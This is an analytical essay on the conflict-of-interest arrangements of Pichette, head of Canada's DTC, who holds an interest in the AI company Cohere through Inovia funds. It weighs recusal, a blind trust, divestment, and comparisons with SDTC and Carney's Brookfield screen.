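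The committee also wanted to ban *apparent* conflicts of interest, as the current commissioner, Konrad von Finckenstein, had recommended. The ethics codes for MPs and public servants already cover apparent conflicts. Michael Wernick, a former head of the public service, objected that perceptions are subjective and hard to legislate. Giorno and Conacher replied that courts already use reasonable-person tests, and that seems right.

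The change might still do less than its supporters hope. Under the commissioner's proposed definition, a well-informed person would have to conclude that a private interest "must have" affected the official's work, which is a strict test. Pichette's situation looks awkward, but it would be hard to conclude that his investments must have affected a decision he left to someone else.

Penalties need reform most urgently. The committee proposed that officials repay any gains from a breach, and that fines rise with the official's authority and the seriousness of the offence. It also wanted penalties to cover conflicts of interest as well as late paperwork. Repayment would matter more than a larger fixed fine to an official whose investments could be worth millions.

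Another recommendation would remove two of the Act's stated purposes, which are to encourage experienced people to take public office and to make it easier to move between business and government. Conacher argued that these purposes undermine the rest of the Act. Von Finckenstein acknowledged that the Act is harder to apply to more experienced people but said the government should want them anyway. Pichette is the kind of recruit the two purposes describe, but deleting them would probably change little in practice because the Act's specific duties would stay the same.

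None of these changes was in the Act as of 21 June 2026, and it is unclear whether the government plans to adopt any of them. John Brassard, the Conservative MP who chairs the ethics committee, was still pressing the issue after the Pichette hearing, saying on 27 November that he wanted Carney to divest fully before the government awarded future contracts, according to Legree (2026) in *Q&A*.

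## Would recusal and a blind trust remove the conflict?

Recusal could remove most of the conflict over Cohere's contracts with DTC, as long as the official who takes over those decisions is independent of Pichette. It would help much less with decisions that affect Cohere without naming it, such as which AI tools every department should use. The blind trust adds only modest protection, because Pichette will know what went into it and the trustee may be unable to sell it for years.

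### Which decisions does his promise cover?

Pichette promised, in McIntyre's wording, to stay out of government business involving Cohere. The table applies that promise to six decisions DTC could face.

| Decision | Does the promise plainly cover it? | Who would decide? |
|---|---|---|
| A contract with Cohere alone | Yes | The chief operating officer |
| A competition in which Cohere bids | Yes for picking the winner, less clearly for writing the requirements | The chief operating officer, but perhaps Pichette in the early stages |
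| A contract for a rival | No, unless Cohere also bid | Pichette |
| A shared AI toolkit for all departments | Only the choice of Cohere's products | Pichette for the overall design, the chief operating officer for Cohere's part |
| A rule favouring Canadian AI suppliers | No | Ministers, probably with advice from Pichette |
| A purchase from another Inovia company | No | Pichette |

The Conflict of Interest Act is broader than the promise. It requires officials to recuse themselves from any decision that would put them in a conflict, whichever company it concerns, so Pichette might have to step aside in some of the cases marked "no". But he would first have to notice those conflicts himself, whereas a colleague can easily catch a file that names Cohere.

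Recusal is more complicated when companies compete for a contract, because decisions made before the bidding can help one of them. Suppose DTC wants an AI assistant for 50,000 public servants. Months before any company bids, someone has to decide whether the software must run on the government's own computers, whether the supplier must be Canadian and how much weight to give to price. The first two requirements could be sensible, but they would also help Cohere, which markets itself as a Canadian provider whose customers keep control of their data. If Pichette approved the requirements in March and stepped aside when Cohere bid in May, he would already have influenced the result. He should stay out from the start whenever Cohere is a likely bidder, which probably means every large purchase of language models.

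The file on a purchase from one of Cohere's rivals might not mention Cohere. If DTC considered buying an assistant from Coveo without a competition, Pichette could help Cohere by turning Coveo down. He might also approve a mediocre product to show that he wasn't favouring Cohere. An outsider would struggle to tell either decision from honest judgment, so the chief operating officer should handle purchases from Cohere's direct competitors too.

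The shared toolkit is the hardest case because it is so central to Pichette's job. According to Hemmadi, one of DTC's main tasks is to roll out a common set of AI and digital tools across the public service. Somebody has to choose the functions, technical standards and models. Pichette could set the budget and timetable and leave the choice of models to his colleague, but a technical standard can determine that choice in advance. If he stays out of the whole project, the government loses much of what it hired him for. A workable rule would be for him to step aside once officials start comparing suppliers or writing requirements that only some suppliers can meet.

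Ministers would decide on a rule favouring Canadian suppliers, but they would presumably ask the head of DTC for advice. Pichette already gave his in a November 2025 submission, in which he asked Ottawa to put "Canadian built-tech" ahead of American products and to let an AI-focused department buy faster with less paperwork, Hemmadi reported. He now runs something close to that department. The Act probably treats such a rule as a general decision, and a recent conflict-of-interest screen did not cover such decisions. François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, kept out of decisions about the Alto high-speed rail project, where someone close to him works, "except for decisions of a general nature", as he told a House of Commons committee.

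Pichette's promise about Cohere would not cover other Inovia companies, such as Hopper, the travel business in which he led an investment. If DTC bought booking software from Hopper, he could have the same kind of financial interest in the deal. DTC needs a current list of the companies Inovia's funds own. Pichette shouldn't maintain the list himself if his trust is to stay blind, but Inovia could send it to the chief operating officer or the Ethics Commissioner.

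### How much could a shareholder gain?

Pichette's holding is not public, so this example uses an invented investor who owns 2 per cent of a fund that owns 5 per cent of Cohere. Leaving aside taxes, fees and the fund managers' share of the profit, the investor indirectly owns 0.1 per cent of Cohere. That stake is worth $35.7 million at the October valuation of $35.7 billion, which McIntyre reported. A 10 per cent rise in Cohere's value would add about $3.6 million. Pichette's own interest could be much larger or smaller, or it could be in a fund that owns no Cohere shares.

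The federal industry department's contract for Cohere's workplace software was worth $965,790. If it raised Cohere's value by the same amount, the hypothetical shareholder would gain $966, too little to risk a career for. On the same assumption, a $1 billion contract of the kind Pichette once proposed would bring the shareholder about $1 million. Investors don't value companies this mechanically, and a large contract might raise Cohere's value by more than its price if they expected others to follow.

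A policy could matter more than either. If a new purchasing rule convinced investors that Cohere had a secure home market, its valuation could plausibly rise by 10 per cent. The promise therefore works better for individual contracts, where the shareholder usually has little at stake, than for policy, where the sums could be far larger.

The hypothetical shareholder also gets the same gain whoever makes the decision. Recusal prevents an official from using public power for private benefit, but the official still benefits from the decision. That is often acceptable. For example, public servants with pensions gain when the economy does well, and nobody expects them to stay out of economic policy. It is harder to accept when a large gain comes from one company and the official runs the agency that buys from it.

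### Can the chief operating officer be independent?

A chief operating officer normally reports to the chief executive, who sets the officer's priorities, judges their performance and can help or hurt their chances of promotion. This could matter even if Pichette said nothing about Cohere, because the officer can read in the newspapers that he wanted the company to be a national champion.

This worry has decent counterarguments. Public servants regularly make decisions their bosses dislike, and purchasing officials and lawyers would also work on a large contract. With so much attention on Cohere, the officer might even be too hard on it. Losing bidders can complain to the Canadian International Trade Tribunal, which hears disputes over federal purchasing, but there were none for Cohere's three known paid contracts since November 2025 because all three came without a competition.

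It would be better for the officer to report to someone outside DTC on everything that involves Cohere. That person would also assess the officer's work on those files, with no say from Pichette. Joël Lightbound, the minister to whom Pichette reports, is the obvious candidate but not ideal, because he signed the 2025 memorandum with Cohere. That gives him a political interest in the company's success, though there is no suggestion of a financial one. A senior official at the Treasury Board Secretariat would have less reason to care whether Cohere did well.

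The Ethics Commissioner could approve the arrangement and publish it, but this may not happen automatically. Champagne set up the Alto screen voluntarily, and the commissioner, Konrad von Finckenstein, considered the link "too remote" to create a conflict. The commissioner's office did not post a notice of that screen because it had not recommended one, according to the Saskatchewan radio station CJME. If the handover to the chief operating officer was Pichette's own idea, the public might never see its terms. Pichette's financial interest in a Cohere investor looks much less remote than Champagne's link to Alto, so there is a strong case for asking the commissioner to make the screen official.

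An MP could request a list of all the government's meetings with DTC and Cohere, along with the topics. The government provided such a list for Brookfield, the investment group where Carney used to work, after a written question in Parliament. Mark Schaan, a senior official at the industry department, described the Brookfield list in February 2026, in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #23 for Science and Research*. A list for DTC and Cohere would show whether Pichette had attended any of the meetings, but it would not reveal a conversation between him and his chief operating officer.

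### The failures at Sustainable Development Technology Canada

Recusal recently went wrong at Sustainable Development Technology Canada (SDTC), a federally funded foundation that gave money to clean technology companies. Its board included people from the industry, so conflicts were bound to come up. In June 2024 the Auditor General found 90 cases, involving nearly $76 million in funding, in which the foundation had not followed its conflict-of-interest policies. That summer the Ethics Commissioner found that the foundation's former chair, Annette Verschuren, had broken the Conflict of Interest Act by failing to recuse herself.

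Leah Lawrence, SDTC's former chief executive, told MPs that from 2015 to 2019 she and Gary Lunn, who was in charge of governance on the board, approached directors together about real and perceived conflicts. Lunn was a former federal minister, and his standing "always carried the day", according to her testimony on openparliament.ca. After he left, SDTC had no one with the same authority to do this.

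Lawrence also gave an example, recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #107 for Industry, Science and Technology*. When she and Lunn raised one director's potential conflict of interest as a consultant to an outside organization, the director stepped back from the organization and recused themselves. About a year after Verschuren became chair, the director told Lawrence that since SDTC now allowed direct conflicts, they would join the board of the organization, which SDTC was funding. Lawrence ran the foundation throughout this period and had reason to stress the board's responsibility, but her account of the change is plausible.

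Lawrence answered to the board and had to ask its members not to interfere in decisions. DTC's chief operating officer would be in much the same position if Pichette took an interest in a Cohere file, and would need someone like Lunn, with enough rank to tell Pichette no.

A log of Pichette's recusals would be useful only if someone outside DTC read it and could act on it. Nathalie Sinclair-Desgagné, a Bloc MP, said SDTC's minutes clearly showed that directors declared conflicts over pandemic relief payments in 2020-21 but did not recuse themselves. The industry department had access to those minutes. Navdeep Bains, a former minister responsible for SDTC, replied that he had received no such information, according to openparliament.ca.

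The comparison is limited because SDTC's directors awarded grants as a group and several had conflicts, whereas DTC has one chief executive, who has publicly named the company he will avoid. No official has found that Pichette failed to recuse himself from anything. The cost of SDTC's failed recusals is also easy to exaggerate. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #147 for Public Accounts*, Conservative MP Michael Cooper told Andrée-Lise Méthot, a venture capitalist and former SDTC director, that $59 million had gone out improperly while she was on the board, just after she said that "no blame was assigned". Cooper was explicitly setting conflicts of interest aside, so his figure does not measure that cost.

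### What can a blind trust hide?

A blind trust works best for publicly traded shares. The trustee can sell them in a few days and buy something else, and the official then no longer knows what the trust owns. At the ethics committee, Liberal MP Abdelhaq Sari asked Justin Beber, the chief operating officer of Brookfield Corporation, whether blind trusts worked. Beber said it was very hard for him to judge, according to openparliament.ca.

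Blind trusts work less well for a stake in a venture fund, because it is hard to sell. It has no public market, the fund's managers usually have to approve a sale, and buyers often want a discount. If Pichette puts an Inovia stake in the trust this winter, he can reasonably assume it will still be there next winter. He will also learn roughly how the stake is doing whenever Cohere announces a financing, because the press will report the price.

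The trust would still protect against some misuse of information. Inovia would send its reports to the trustee, so Pichette would no longer get private news about the companies in its funds. He also couldn't use what he learned in government to decide when to sell. But the trust would do little about his incentive to help Cohere.

If the trust sold Pichette's interest in Cohere, he wouldn't know, so he would have to keep avoiding the company over an interest he no longer had. MPs wouldn't know either, and would presumably keep asking about the interest.

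### Would selling be better?

If Pichette sold everything connected with Inovia and said so publicly, the financial conflict would mostly end. He could then work on the toolkit and on policy for Canadian suppliers, where recusal works poorly. People might still think he was loyal to a company he had helped direct, but he would no longer gain from its success.

It is hard to find a buyer at a fair price. At a 20 per cent discount, for example, the invented shareholder would give up about $7.1 million of the $35.7 million. Carried interest, a partner's share of a fund's future profits, is even harder to sell because nobody knows what it will be worth. The natural buyers are Inovia and its remaining partners, who know the fund best. But they also own companies that may sell to DTC, and a generous price would look like a favour to DTC's chief executive. An independent valuation would help show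 that the price was fair.

A sale now would also come after the October financing, which Ottawa joined and which valued Cohere at more than three and a half times its 2025 value. Critics would say, with some justification, that the seller had profited from the government's investment. A sale before Pichette took the job would have been less open to that criticism.

A less burdensome option might achieve most of the same thing. Pichette could have his Inovia interest valued as of the day he took office and promise to give any later gain to charity. For example, if the invented shareholder's stake was worth $30 million that day and $35.7 million after the October financing, the shareholder would keep $30 million and give away $5.7 million. The trustee could carry out the promise without telling Pichette what the trust held. Pichette would still have some incentive to help Cohere, because he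 would lose money if it did badly, but he could no longer get richer by helping it. He already plans to give away his government stipend, according to CP24, but giving away these gains could be much more useful.

### How does Carney's screen compare?

Prime Minister Carney has a similar arrangement on a larger scale. He chaired the board of Brookfield Asset Management until January 2025 and held 409,300 of its stock options at the end of 2024, worth about US$6.8 million, according to *The Prime Minister Still Holds $6.8 Million in Brookfield Stock Options* (2026), an article on the civic website Parliament Audit. He put his assets in a blind trust. His chief of staff, Marc-André Blanchard, and the Clerk of the Privy Council, who heads the public service, run a screen to keep him away from decisions about Brookfield.

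The commissioner wanted the screen as well as the trust because Carney knew which companies he had put in the trust and might realize that a decision would raise their value. The same reasoning applies to Pichette and is a good reason for him to recuse himself even with his trust.

Carney's arrangement has two advantages over what Pichette has described. Its terms are public, as the Privy Council Office told the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics in November 2025, so people can criticize them in detail. It also relies on two people, one of them a non-partisan official. But both owe their jobs to Carney, so the arrangement has the same basic weakness as a handover to a chief operating officer.

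One MP asked Blanchard why Carney had not sold his shares and spared everyone the pressure. Blanchard replied that the situation wasn't unusual and pointed to Nigel Wright, former prime minister Stephen Harper's chief of staff. Wright had a blind trust and investments in 40 businesses, Blanchard said, and set up a "wall of ethics" for them, according to openparliament.ca. Wright came from the private equity firm Onex, so his holdings may have been more like Pichette's than Carney's are. The precedent shows that governments of both parties have accepted such arrangements, but it provides little evidence of how well they worked.

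Pichette's job is also much narrower than a prime minister's. A prime minister's decisions affect almost every industry, and a conflict-of-interest screen can't catch them all without keeping the prime minister from governing. A colleague could realistically intercept every Cohere file before it reached Pichette. But his agency is a customer of Cohere and advises on the market in which Cohere sells, so the conflict may affect a larger share of his work than of a prime minister's.

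### The case for the arrangement

The government has a reasonable defence. Few people understand both large technology companies and Canadian startups, and many of them own shares in the firms they know. The fellowships the Prime Minister's Office announced for DTC are meant to help with that shortage. McLauchlan reported that Diederik van Liere, the agency's new technology chief, is coming from Wealthsimple through a federal exchange program for temporary postings. If Ottawa excluded everyone with a stake in Canadian technology, it would have to choose mainly from career officials and foreigners.

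Pichette's agency also did not negotiate the $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, which McIntyre attributed to a separate federal corporation. Critics who imply that he could give Cohere that amount are wrong. DTC's known spending on Cohere is tiny by comparison, though a toolkit for the whole public service could change that.

Strict rules may also deter good candidates. An executive who had to sell a venture stake at a steep discount, pay tax on the gain and then work for $1 a year might decline. The number who would is hard to know because people rarely announce that they have turned down a government job. The United States reduces this cost by letting many federal appointees defer capital gains tax when ethics rules require them to sell, and Canada could do the same.

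But this argument is mainly about forced sales. It doesn't justify keeping the screen's terms private, leaving other Inovia companies out of the screen, or letting Pichette supervise the person who decides on Cohere. The government could fix all three at no cost to him, without waiting for the trust or a change in the law.
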